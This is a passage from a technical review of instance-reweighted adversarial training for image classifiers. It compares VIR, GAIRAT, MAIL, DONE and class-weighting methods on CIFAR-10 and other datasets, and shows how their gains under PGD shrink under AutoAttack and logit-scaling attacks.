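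VIR adds one run of the network on the clean images to plain adversarial training, which otherwise never uses them. VIR-TRADES already includes that run to compute its loss. The burn-in period covers 75 of the 115 epochs, and weighting starts immediately after the first tenfold cut in the learning rate.

Unlike GAIRAT and MAIL, VIR doesn't normalize the weights. This matters most for VIR-AT, where an easy image's weight falls from 1 to about 0.007 when the burn-in ends. In a batch with equal numbers of the three invented images above, the average weight would be about 0.04. If their losses were equal, the gradient of the loss would shrink to about a twenty-sixth of its size, on top of the cut in the learning rate. But weight decay, which pulls all the parameters slightly towards zero at every update, would keep its full strength.

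The baseline gives every image a weight of 1, so VIR-AT differs from it in the overall size of its updates as well as in its emphasis on hard images. A better control would give every image the same weight, set at each epoch to VIR-AT's average. Fakorede and colleagues did not run this control, so some of VIR-AT's effect could come from smaller updates late in training, when robust overfitting usually sets in.

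### What each component contributes

The ablation tests each score separately. All figures are averages over four runs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Square and SPSA are the two attacks that use no gradients.

| Loss | Weight | Natural | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack | Square | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cross-entropy | Equal | 84.12% | 51.58% | 51.75% | 47.92% | 55.32% | 56.85% |
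| | $S_v$ | 84.35% | 54.50% | 49.61% | 45.48% | 54.68% | 56.08% |
| | $S_d$ | 83.90% | 51.17% | 51.90% | 47.95% | 56.22% | 56.25% |
| | $S_v \cdot S_d + \beta$ | 84.59% | 56.42% | 52.18% | 48.21% | 56.89% | 57.35% |
| TRADES | Equal | 83.56% | 52.07% | 52.26% | 48.32% | 55.47% | 56.36% |
| | $S_v$ | 77.95% | 54.21% | 51.70% | 49.95% | 55.18% | 56.11% |
| | $S_d$ | 86.59% | 49.71% | 49.65% | 46.77% | 54.97% | 55.85% |
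| | $S_v \cdot S_d + \beta$ | 82.03% | 54.86% | 53.11% | 51.03% | 56.58% | 57.80% |

With plain adversarial training, weighting by clean confidence alone raises accuracy under PGD-100 by 2.9 points but lowers it under AutoAttack by 2.4 points. This is the paper's clearest test of such weighting, and MAIL-AT showed the same pattern. Accuracy also falls slightly under Square and SPSA, so the network is less robust even to attackers that can't use its gradients.

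The divergence alone changes little. The full weight gains 4.8 points under PGD-100 but only 0.3 under AutoAttack, which is less than the baseline's standard deviation of 0.35 between runs. The two single-score versions leave out $\beta$, so the table doesn't show the effect of combining the scores without $\beta$. A separate run with both scores and no $\beta$ reached 47.32% under AutoAttack, still below equal weights. The divergence thus seems to recover most of the accuracy lost to $S_v$, and $\beta$, which sets the lower limit on the weights, recovers the rest.

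With TRADES, each score used alone seems mainly to change the overall strength of the KL penalty. $S_v$ multiplies the penalty by 5.9 at a clean confidence of 0.1 and by 1 at 0.7. It lowers natural accuracy by 5.6 points and raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6. $S_d$ is probably below 1 for most images, which weakens the penalty. It raises natural accuracy by 3.0 points and lowers accuracy under every attack. Raising or lowering the TRADES constant would shift these accuracies in the same directions. Only the full weight improves accuracy under all five attacks, and it lowers natural accuracy by 1.5 points.

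### An earlier exponential weight

Evidence that exponential weights help mainly against PGD has been available since 2020. Zeng and colleagues used a weight based on the probability margin, $e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{PM}(x')}$. It resembles $S_v$ but depends on the adversarial prediction instead of clean confidence, and it has no normalization or lower limit like $\beta$.

Unlike the other schemes, theirs uses the weight inside the attack too. PGD then climbs the product of the weight and the loss, whose gradient is

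$$e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{PM}}\,\big(\nabla \ell - \alpha\,\ell\,\nabla \mathrm{PM}\big).$$

The factor in front is always positive, and PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so the factor has no effect on the step. The second term in brackets steers the attack towards lowering the margin directly, so a network trained on such examples should better resist attacks on the margin.

They test this in an appendix to their paper, using TRADES, ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. They attack the model with the usual PGD-20 on the cross-entropy and with PGD-20 on a margin loss.

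| $\alpha$ in training | PGD-20, cross-entropy | PGD-20, margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 53.38% | 49.50% |
| 0.1 | 54.10% | 50.34% |
| 1.0 | 54.05% | 49.66% |
| 1.5 | 53.91% | 48.98% |
| 2.0 | 54.10% | 48.95% |

The weights helped against the margin attack only when they were almost equal. The largest possible weight is 1.2 times the smallest at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 55 times the smallest at $\alpha = 2$. The ordinary PGD results are almost the same at both settings.

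The margin attack also removed nearly all of the benefit against attackers who prefer vulnerable images. For an attacker with moderately uneven preferences, weights with $\alpha = 2$ raised accuracy from 33.36% to 36.36% under the usual PGD-20, but only from 25.64% to 25.70% under the margin version.

### Results against equal weights

Fakorede and colleagues compared VIR with equal weights on four datasets. The fourth, Tiny ImageNet, has 200 classes and is a reduced version of a larger image collection. Each table cell gives the accuracy with equal weights, then with VIR. The network is ResNet-18 except where stated, and the PGD attack takes 100 steps, or 20 on Tiny ImageNet.

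| Dataset | Training loss | Natural | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial cross-entropy | 84.12 → 84.59% | 51.58 → 56.42% | 47.92 → 48.21% |
| | TRADES | 83.56 → 82.03% | 52.07 → 54.86% | 48.32 → 51.03% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | Adversarial cross-entropy | 86.17 → 87.13% | 54.45 → 59.82% | 51.90 → 51.94% |
| | TRADES | 85.20 → 84.95% | 54.81 → 57.56% | 53.09 → 54.55% |
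| SVHN | Adversarial cross-entropy | 92.94 → 91.65% | 54.74 → 61.52% | 45.94 → 45.91% |
| | TRADES | 92.14 → 89.24% | 55.24 → 58.63% | 45.64 → 50.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial cross-entropy | 59.60 → 59.85% | 28.57 → 32.06% | 24.75 → 24.73% |
| | TRADES | 60.73 → 59.20% | 29.83 → 31.69% | 24.83 → 26.25% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial cross-entropy | 48.79 → 49.09% | 23.96 → 26.65% | 18.06 → 18.42% |
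| | TRADES | 49.11 → 51.17% | 22.89 → 25.82% | 16.81 → 18.68% |

Compared with equal weights, VIR-AT raises accuracy under PGD by 2.7 to 6.8 points but changes accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.4. GAIRAT and MAIL-AT did worse, falling below equal weights under AutoAttack in the same tests. Still, VIR-AT's PGD gains are almost no evidence of robustness to stronger attacks. On WRN-34-10, the difference between accuracy under PGD-100 and AutoAttack grew from 2.6 points with equal weights to 7.9 with VIR-AT.

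VIR-AT does slightly better under attacks that don't use gradients. On the same network, it raised accuracy from 61.05% to 62.59% under SPSA and from 60.12% to 60.51% under Square. These small gains suggest that its robustness isn't simply due to uninformative gradients. It also raised natural accuracy by a point on this network, so it may be slightly better than plain adversarial training even if the two are equally robust.

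VIR-TRADES improved under AutoAttack in all five settings, by 2.7 and 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, 4.4 on SVHN, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on Tiny ImageNet. MART, whose weights are much milder, did better than both versions of VIR on Tiny ImageNet, with 19.23%.

Some of the baselines may not have been trained with exactly the same settings as VIR. On CIFAR-100, the natural and PGD-100 accuracies for TRADES match those in the 2021 MAIL paper to two decimal places, so Fakorede and colleagues may have reused them.

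They also tested VIR by training a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with 20 million additional images generated by a diffusion model.

| Training method | Natural | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 91.56% | 66.23% | 65.62% | 62.42% |
| VIR-AT | 92.69% | 67.98% | 66.95% | 62.95% |
| TRADES | 90.33% | 65.74% | 64.01% | 63.03% |
| VIR-TRADES | 89.73% | 67.23% | 65.47% | 64.31% |

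The generated images improved accuracy under AutoAttack by about ten points for every method. VIR added 0.5 points to plain adversarial training and 1.3 to TRADES. Networks trained on this much data usually overfit less, so these gains are harder to attribute to reduced overfitting than the gains from training on 50,000 images.

### A stronger penalty in VIR-TRADES

VIR-TRADES may also succeed because it puts a larger multiplier on the KL term, which could raise robustness even if every image were weighted equally. In the reported settings, the TRADES baseline multiplies this term by 4 on ResNet-18 and by 6 on WRN-34-10. VIR-TRADES multiplies it by $5w$, and $w$ is never below 1.6 once the burn-in ends, so every image then gets a multiplier of at least 8, twice the baseline's on ResNet-18.

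Experiments by Xu and colleagues allow a rough comparison. When they raised the constant from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10 with equal weights, natural accuracy fell by 5.0 points and accuracy under PGD rose by 8.4, a gain of 1.7 points for each point lost. On ResNet-18, VIR-TRADES gained 1.8 points under PGD-100 for each point of natural accuracy lost. A stronger penalty could therefore account for that result, although changing the constant may have a different effect between 4 and 8 than between 1 and 6.

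The results on WRN-34-10 are harder to explain this way. VIR-TRADES gained 2.8 points there under PGD-100 and 1.5 under AutoAttack, while natural accuracy fell by only 0.25. On Tiny ImageNet, natural accuracy rose by two points, whereas a stronger penalty would normally lower it. The weights themselves may help in these cases. Training ordinary TRADES with a constant of 8 or more after epoch 75 would test this directly.

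### Whether the hard classes gained

VIR gives the hard classes more weight, as intended. Fakorede and colleagues added up the weights of the images in each class. In both versions of VIR, cats had the largest total and cars the smallest. They also report higher accuracy on the harder classes, but show it only in confusion matrices, which count how often the network mistakes one class for another.

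Those matrices show results under the PGD-100 attack. VIR-AT's overall gain of nearly five points under that attack almost disappears under AutoAttack, so its gains on individual classes might disappear too. The evidence that VIR-TRADES helps weak classes is stronger, but TRADES also helps the weakest class without unequal weights. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy under AutoAttack on the least robust CIFAR-10 class was 18.8% with plain adversarial training and 24.5% with unweighted TRADES. A stronger KL penalty in VIR-TRADES could have helped cats without giving their examples extra weight.

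### Weights for whole classes

A more direct remedy for unequal robustness between classes is to give all the images in a class the same weight. Xu and colleagues tried this in 2020. Their method started from a robust network, measured each class's errors on held-out images, and raised the weight of any class whose error exceeded the average by more than a set amount. It treated errors on clean images separately from errors that appear only under attack.

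The weights worked better on clean errors than on attack-caused errors. On the worst class, accuracy on clean images rose from 66.2% to 77.5%, and accuracy under PGD rose from 17.3% to 26.7%. Average accuracy under PGD fell by 1.2 points. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues raised only the weight on attack-caused errors for deer, up to 4.5 times that of the other classes. This reduced those errors, but the network misclassified more clean deer images. They concluded that weights alone would not equalize robustness, and added larger perturbations for the weak classes.

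Later methods took the weights from theory instead of hand-made rules. The method that Zhi and colleagues proposed in 2025, CODAT, looks for the mixture of classes that would give the network the highest average loss, among all mixtures close enough to an equal one. This problem has an exact solution. If $R_k$ is the adversarial loss of class $k$, and $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of these losses over the classes, the weight relative to an equal share is

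$$w_k = 1 + \sqrt{\eta}\;\frac{R_k - \bar R}{s}.$$

The constant $\eta$ limits how far the mixture can depart from equality. With $\eta = 0.25$, a class whose loss is two standard deviations above the mean gets twice the normal weight, and one whose loss is one standard deviation below gets half. With $\eta = 0.5$, however, a class whose loss is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean would have a slightly negative weight, so training would push its loss up.

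Zhi and colleagues compared CODAT with earlier methods on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18. WAT, a 2023 method, shifts weight towards whichever class is doing worst.

| Method | Natural, average | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.81% | 47.01% | 18.80% |
| TRADES | 82.38% | 49.52% | 24.50% |
| WAT | 80.05% | 46.80% | 30.90% |
| CODAT | 80.62% | 46.57% | 32.30% |

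CODAT raised the worst class's accuracy under AutoAttack by 13.5 points and lowered the average by only 0.4, though it also lost 3.2 points of natural accuracy. Unequal weights can thus have a large effect even under a strong attack, but they do so by shifting robustness from easy classes to hard ones. Class weights are also much milder than VIR-AT's example weights, and a few mislabelled or unusual images have little influence on a class's average loss. On CIFAR-100, the worst class improved only from 1% to 2%, which is one more test image out of a hundred.

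Two other methods use distillation, in which a small student network learns to match the predictions of a larger robust teacher. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends a 2024 method and changes the labels instead of the weights. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities, which are made sharper for hard classes and more even for easy ones. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this adjustment raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.5% to 31.0% over the same distillation method without it. The average fell from 51.25% to 50.25%.

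Adding class weights raised worst-class accuracy only to 31.8%, a gain of eight images in a class with 1,000 test images. Zhao and colleagues also tested an older method that sets class weights from the number of PGD steps needed to fool the network, much like GAIRAT's count. With the same distillation method and settings, its worst-class accuracy was 25.4%.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *FERD*, trained a student model on synthetic images, without access to the original training images. They averaged the teacher's adversarial probability margins in each class and generated more images of the classes with low averages. The least robust class made up 31% of the synthetic images, instead of 10%. In their CIFAR-10 ablation, this raised worst-class PGD accuracy from 34.6% to 38.6% and average PGD accuracy from 54.4% to 55.1%, but lowered average clean accuracy by 0.6 points. The ablation didn't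 include AutoAttack.

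## How hyperparameters set the gap between large and small weights

MART, GAIRAT, MAIL and VIR base their weights on different scores, but a few hyperparameters determine how much of each batch meaningfully influences training. A steep weight function can leave most images with almost no influence, and a mild one is nearly the same as equal weighting.

### One batch under several weight functions

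Suppose a batch has five images with clean confidences of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted images that the batch is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective number of images, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is 5 when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single image has all the weight. If the images' gradients are independent and equally variable, their weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ images.

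MART's factor gives weights of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Their sum is 2.5 and the sum of their squares is 1.65, so the effective sample size is 6.25/1.65, or about 3.8. The table gives each image's share of the total weight. The VIR rows use only the score $S_v$. The MAIL rows use margins, calculated on the assumption that all the probability not assigned to the correct class goes to one wrong class. This gives clean margins of −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

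| Weight function | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5.0 |
| MAIL-TRADES (slope 2, offset 0) | 33% | 28% | 20% | 12% | 7% | 4.1 |
| MART's factor | 36% | 28% | 20% | 12% | 4% | 3.8 |
| VIR's $S_v$, $\gamma = 3$ | 47% | 26% | 14% | 8% | 4% | 3.1 |
| MAIL-AT (slope 10, offset −0.5) | 78% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.0002% | 1.5 |
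| VIR's $S_v$, $\gamma = 10$ | 86% | 12% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 1.3 |

MAIL-TRADES is slightly flatter than MART's factor, while MAIL-AT gives more than 99% of the weight to two images.

GAIRAT's weight depends on the attack-step count κ, which we can't work out from clean confidence. With $\lambda = -1$ and $K = 10$, the formula simplifies to the sigmoid $\sigma(8 - 2\kappa)$. An image with κ = 0 gets a weight of 0.9997, one with κ = 4 gets 0.5, and one with κ = 10 gets about 0.000006. The largest weight is about 160,000 times the smallest.

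That ratio alone is a poor guide to how many images carry much weight. For five images with κ = 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, GAIRAT's largest weight is about 3,000 times its smallest, the same ratio as for $S_v$ at $\gamma = 10$ in the table. But GAIRAT's effective sample size is 2.8, more than twice that of $S_v$, because its sigmoid levels off and gives the two hardest images nearly equal weights. The exponential in $S_v$ keeps rising, so the single hardest image gets most of the weight.

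### Slope and offset

In $S_v$, $\gamma$ acts as the slope. Two images whose clean confidences differ by $\Delta$ have weights that differ by a factor of $e^{\gamma\Delta}$. For a difference of 0.5, this factor is 4.5 at $\gamma = 3$ and 148 at $\gamma = 10$. MAIL's slope works the same way for images with margins well above the offset. GAIRAT has a fixed slope, and once κ is past the midpoint, each further attack step divides the weight by about 7.4.

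The offset sets where MAIL's sigmoid levels off. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe it as setting how many images get relatively large weights. Its effect can be as large as the slope's. If MAIL-AT kept its slope of 10 but used an offset of 0, the effective sample size in the example would rise from 1.5 to 2.8, and the raw weight of an image exactly on the decision boundary would rise from 0.007 to 0.5. MAIL-AT's offset of −0.5 therefore concentrates the weight on images well past the boundary. GAIRAT's $\lambda$ plays the same role as the offset, with the midpoint at κ = 5 + λ when $K = 10$.

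Across the full range of margins, from −1 to 1, MAIL-AT's largest raw weight is about three million times its smallest, compared with 7.4 times for MAIL-TRADES.

### The floor, the scale and normalization

VIR adds a constant $\beta$ to every weight, which affects the smallest weights most. If the divergence $S_d$ were 0.2 for every image in the five-image batch, then with VIR-AT's settings of $\alpha = 7$ and $\gamma = 10$ but with $\beta = 0$, the hardest image would have about 3,000 times the weight of the easiest. Raising $\beta$ to 0.007 reduces that ratio to 73, and raising it to 0.1 reduces it to 6. In real training the gap would often be smaller, since $S_d$ tends to be low for images that the network already misclassifies.

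The scale $\alpha$ multiplies $S_v$. Fakorede and colleagues introduce it for numerical stability, to keep the scores from becoming too small to be useful, but it does more than that. VIR-AT's update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i w_i \nabla \ell_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\beta$ is 0, doubling $\alpha$ doubles every weight, which changes the update exactly as doubling $\eta$ would, apart from weight decay. The shares and the effective sample size stay the same.

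With a positive floor, raising $\alpha$ also widens the gap between large and small weights, because the floor becomes relatively less important. In the example with $\beta = 0.007$, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 7 increases the average weight from 0.024 to 0.126 and reduces the effective sample size from 2.1 to 1.4. In VIR-TRADES, a larger $\alpha$ also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the clean cross-entropy, which is unweighted.

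If VIR divided its weights by their batch average, their overall size would no longer depend on the hyperparameters, and multiplying $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by the same number would change nothing. Normalizing would also change how VIR treats hard images. After normalization, MAIL-AT gives the hardest image in the example 3.9 times the weight it would have under equal weighting. VIR-AT, which doesn't normalize, gives that image a weight of 0.52, compared with 1 under equal weighting, and gives the other four images even lower weights.

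### The burn-in period

VIR weights examples equally during a burn-in period that covers most of training, and the learning rate is much lower in the weighted epochs that follow. With ResNet-18, it is 0.01 for the first 75 epochs, 0.001 for the next 15 and 0.0001 for the last 25. The weighted epochs make up about a third of the run but only about 2% of the learning rate summed over all epochs. Unequal weighting still changed accuracy under PGD by nearly five points.

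During a long burn-in, the network learns its general features under equal weights. The unequal weights then affect the fine adjustments, so a steep weighting function can still do harm.

### Exponential weights as a worst case

The exponential function in VIR has a justification that its designers don't give. Imagine an opponent who chooses the weights to make the total loss as large as possible, but pays a penalty for moving away from equal weights. For $n$ images with losses $\ell_i$, the opponent solves

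$$\max_{w} \; \sum_i w_i \ell_i \; - \; \tau \sum_i w_i \log(n w_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence between the chosen weights and equal weights of $1/n$. The constant $\tau$ sets the price of inequality. Adding a multiplier $\mu$ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to $w_i$ to zero gives

$$\ell_i - \tau \log(n w_i) - \tau - \mu = 0.$$

Since $\tau$, $\mu$ and $n$ are the same for every image, they cancel when the weights are made to add up to 1:

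$$w_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

A very large $\tau$ makes the weights equal. As $\tau$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the image with the largest loss.

VIR's score has this form if the loss is $1 - p_y(x)$, the factor that MART uses directly as a weight:

$$e^{-\gamma p_y(x)} = e^{-\gamma}\, e^{\gamma(1 - p_y(x))} \;\propto\; e^{(1 - p_y(x))/\tau}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

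VIR-AT's $\gamma = 10$ corresponds to $\tau = 0.1$, and VIR-TRADES's $\gamma = 3$ to $\tau = 0.33$.

The choice of loss matters as much as $\tau$. VIR's score, $1 - p_y(x)$, lies between 0 and 1, so no weight can exceed another by more than a factor of $e^\gamma$, which is about 22,000 at $\gamma = 10$. Cross-entropy has no upper limit and gives a weight of $p_y^{-1/\tau}$. At $\tau = 0.1$, an image with probability 0.1 gets 59,049 times the weight of one with probability 0.3. With VIR's score at $\gamma = 10$, the ratio is only 7.4.

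The derivation supports VIR's choice of function only loosely. If the opponent and the network use the same loss, substituting the optimal weights back gives a single objective for training to minimize,

$$\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big),$$

and its gradient is the weighted sum of the images' gradients. VIR-AT instead takes its score from the clean prediction but minimizes the adversarial cross-entropy. It also multiplies the score by $S_d$ and adds a floor. Its weights are therefore not the worst case for the loss it minimizes. Even a method that followed the derivation exactly would be preparing for a test set in which hard images are unusually common, whereas benchmarks count every test image equally.

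### Doubly robust reweighting

In *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023) use the same loss to train the network and to weight the examples. Their algorithm, DONE, computes exponential weights from the adversarial loss. They call the method doubly robust because it prepares the network for both the worst perturbation of each image and the worst weighting of the images.

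DONE lowers $\tau$ during training instead of using a separate burn-in period. Over 60 epochs, $\tau$ starts at 10, drops to 1 at epoch 40 and to 0.1 at epoch 50. If the five probabilities in the example batch were the true-class probabilities under attack and the loss were cross-entropy, the effective sample size would fall from 5.0 to 2.7 and then to almost exactly 1. DONE therefore weights examples almost equally for the first two-thirds of training and extremely unequally at the end.

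The objective contains the logarithm of an average over the whole training set, and a single batch gives a biased estimate of that logarithm. DONE therefore divides each exponential by a running average from recent batches, so an image's weight depends less on which other images are in its batch than in GAIRAT or MAIL. Sow and colleagues also add a barrier that keeps perturbations strictly inside the allowed ball, so that the gradient can account for how the attack changes with the network's parameters.

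The proof that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero assumes that each image has a single best perturbation, but Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with nearly the same loss. The proof also covers only the training objective, so it doesn't guarantee better accuracy on test images.

The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. DONE-GD takes attack steps along the gradient, DONE-PGD uses only the gradient's sign, and DONE-Adam uses an optimizer that adapts the step size. The fourth column gives accuracy on the 30% of classes most vulnerable to PGD.

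| Method | Natural | PGD-20 | PGD-20, weakest classes | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 82.10% | 49.29% | 28.35% | 45.22% |
| Zeng and colleagues' weights | 81.60% | 49.53% | 31.24% | 40.90% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 37.45% | 41.10% |
| MAIL | 83.47% | 55.12% | 37.30% | 44.08% |
| DONE-GD | 82.91% | 57.65% | 40.13% | 45.58% |
| DONE-PGD | 81.68% | 58.71% | 40.27% | 44.41% |
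| DONE-Adam | 82.25% | 58.51% | 40.36% | 44.20% |

DONE-GD gained 8.4 points under PGD-20 but only 0.4 under AutoAttack, and the other two versions fell below equal weights under AutoAttack. Sow and colleagues blame the heuristic weights in GAIRAT and MAIL for those methods' losses under AutoAttack. Weights derived from theory avoided most of the loss, but the large gain under PGD mostly didn't carry over to the stronger attack. The improvement on the weakest classes is known only under PGD. Sow and colleagues also didn't train an equally weighted network with DONE-GD's attack, so even the 0.4 points may not come from the weights.

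Results were more favourable on SVHN, where DONE-Adam raised accuracy from 57.82% to 65.72% under PGD-20 and from 46.27% to 49.13% under AutoAttack. It also gained two points under AutoAttack on STL-10, which has ten classes similar to CIFAR-10's but only 500 training images per class. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with very uneven class sizes, both versions tested scored slightly below equal weights.

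Sow and colleagues show examples of the images with the largest weights. Many contain only part of an object or have a confusing background, such as a photograph labelled "deer" that also shows a car. With $\tau = 0.1$, a difference of 0.46 in loss changes an image's weight a hundredfold, so a few ambiguous photographs can dominate a batch late in training.

### Sweeps of VIR's settings

Fakorede and colleagues varied $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table lists some of their VIR-AT results alongside the effective sample size and average weight in the five-image example, again with a divergence of 0.2 for each image.

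| $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Effective sample size | Average weight | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 57.20% | 47.32% |
| 7 | 10 | 0.007 | 1.4 | 0.13 | 56.42% | 48.21% |
| 7 | 6 | 0.007 | 1.9 | 0.23 | 55.82% | 47.70% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.007 | 2.1 | 0.02 | 54.38% | 48.25% |
| 7 | 10 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.22 | 53.52% | 48.17% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.007 | 3.9 | 0.61 | 54.75% | 47.89% |
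| Equal weights | | | 5.0 | 1.00 | 51.58% | 47.92% |

Accuracy under PGD-100 mostly rises as the weights become more unequal, except at $\gamma = 2$. Accuracy under AutoAttack shows no such trend and stays between 47.3% and 48.3% across all VIR-AT sweeps, while accuracy under PGD-100 ranges from 53.5% to 57.2%. Raising $\gamma$ from 2 to 10 adds 1.7 points under PGD-100 and 0.3 under AutoAttack. Removing the floor gives the highest accuracy under PGD-100 and the lowest under AutoAttack.

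Someone who chose these settings by PGD accuracy alone would therefore pick the steepest weights and the least robust network. The GAIRAT paper may have made this mistake when it chose its main weight formula over two flatter ones based on accuracy under PGD-20. With $\lambda = 0$, the main formula's largest weight is about 22,000 times its smallest, compared with 148 times for the ordinary sigmoid.

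The sweep also suggests that the inequality of the weights is a more likely cause of VIR-AT's PGD gains than smaller updates late in training. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 7 makes the average weight in the example about five times as large, yet accuracy under PGD-100 rises by two points. If small updates were the main cause, the gain should have shrunk.

Some weighting parameters affect accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack similarly. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) tests a range of values for a constant that increases the emphasis on matching a teacher network's predictions for clean images. Small values improve clean accuracy with little loss of robustness, while very large ones substantially reduce accuracy under both attacks. A test with PGD alone would also have revealed this ordinary trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

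### Separating penalty strength from inequality in VIR-TRADES

VIR-TRADES weights examples much more evenly than VIR-AT. With its default settings of $\alpha = 8$, $\gamma = 3$ and $\beta = 1.6$, the effective sample size in the example is 4.8 out of 5, and the hardest image gets only 1.6 times the weight of the easiest. The sweep helps to separate the effects of these slightly unequal weights and the stronger KL penalty.

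| $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Natural | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (TRADES) | | | 83.56% | 52.07% | 48.32% |
| 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 82.10% | 54.07% | 50.08% |
| 7 | 3 | 1.6 | 82.05% | 54.52% | 50.52% |
| 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 82.03% | 54.86% | 51.03% |
| 8 | 1 | 1.6 | 81.05% | 53.96% | 49.89% |
| 8 | 4 | 1.6 | 81.91% | 54.42% | 50.34% |
| 8 | 3 | 2.0 | 80.86% | 54.58% | 50.56% |

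In the row with $\alpha = 1$, the weights in the example differ by only 8%, but the KL term has a multiplier of about 8.3, compared with 4 for ordinary TRADES. This row is therefore close to a test of a stronger penalty with equal weights. It gains 1.8 of the 2.7 points that VIR-TRADES gains under AutoAttack, so about two-thirds of the improvement on ResNet-18 probably comes from the stronger penalty.

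Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 8 adds the remaining point with almost no change in natural accuracy. Strengthening the penalty alone would normally reduce natural accuracy, so this is some of the better evidence that mildly unequal weights help. The results for $\gamma = 1$ agree. That setting has a stronger average penalty and flatter weights than the default, but it scores one point lower on natural accuracy and 1.1 points lower on AutoAttack accuracy.

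The remaining gain may still be overstated. Under AutoAttack, the default setting is about half a point better than its nearest neighbours in every direction, while accuracy at $\alpha = 3$ and $\alpha = 7$ differs by only 0.1 points. Fakorede and colleagues say they determined the values heuristically. If they chose them by test accuracy, the default would look slightly better than it is.

### Step, hinge and sigmoid weights

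Wang, Liu and colleagues tested whether the exact shape of MAIL's weight function matters. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss and three different functions of the probability margin:

| Function | Formula | Natural | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | $\sigma(-\gamma(\mathrm{PM} - \beta))$ | 81.84% | 53.68% | 50.60% |
| Step | 0.8 if $\mathrm{PM} \le \beta$, otherwise 0.2 | 81.11% | 53.53% | 50.30% |
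| Hinge | $\max(0, \gamma(\mathrm{PM} - \beta))$ | 80.17% | 52.23% | 43.40% |

The step function has only two weights, but it did almost as well as the sigmoid under AutoAttack. With the threshold at 0, its effective sample size in the example is 3.9, close to the sigmoid's 4.1. This suggests that a smooth function isn't essential when the weights are mild, although Wang, Liu and colleagues think the sigmoid did slightly better because it distinguishes more levels of vulnerability.

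The hinge result is harder to interpret because the formula, as printed, runs opposite to MAIL's purpose. Every image with a margin below $\beta$ gets a weight of zero, and the weight then rises with the margin, so the hardest images get no weight and the safest get the most. The paper also states that images below the threshold have zero weight when it explains the poor result.

If the formula is correct, the experiment shows that removing the KL penalty from hard images and emphasizing easy ones reduces AutoAttack accuracy by 4.7 points compared with unweighted TRADES. If the formula has the wrong sign, the easy images received the zero weights instead, and the same drop would be evidence against neglecting them. The effective sample size can't show whether the sign is right, because with a threshold of 0 it is 1.8 in the example either way.

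## Gains that shrink or reverse under stronger attacks

Most of the reported gains from unequal weights were measured with PGD attacks on the cross-entropy, the same loss that the networks minimize in training. The methods rank very differently under attacks that use a different loss or no gradients. Researchers mostly agree on this pattern but disagree about its cause.

### The logit-scaling attack

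In 2021, Dorjan Hitaj and colleagues showed that a very small change to PGD removed GAIRAT's lead. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, they multiply the network's logits by a constant $\alpha$ before the softmax while the attack searches for a perturbation. The constant doesn't change which class the network predicts.

The tested values of $\alpha$ ranged from 0.01 to 100. The results below are for WRN-32-10 trained only on CIFAR-10. Those for $\alpha = 1$, which is ordinary PGD, come from the original papers.

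| Training method | PGD-20, $\alpha = 1$ | PGD-20, $\alpha = 10$ | PGD+, $\alpha = 1$ | PGD+, $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Scaling made the attack stronger against GAIRAT and weaker against the other two. Under the strongest attack on each network, standard training has 46.1% accuracy and GAIRAT has 43.3%, so GAIRAT's seven-point lead becomes a deficit of nearly three points.

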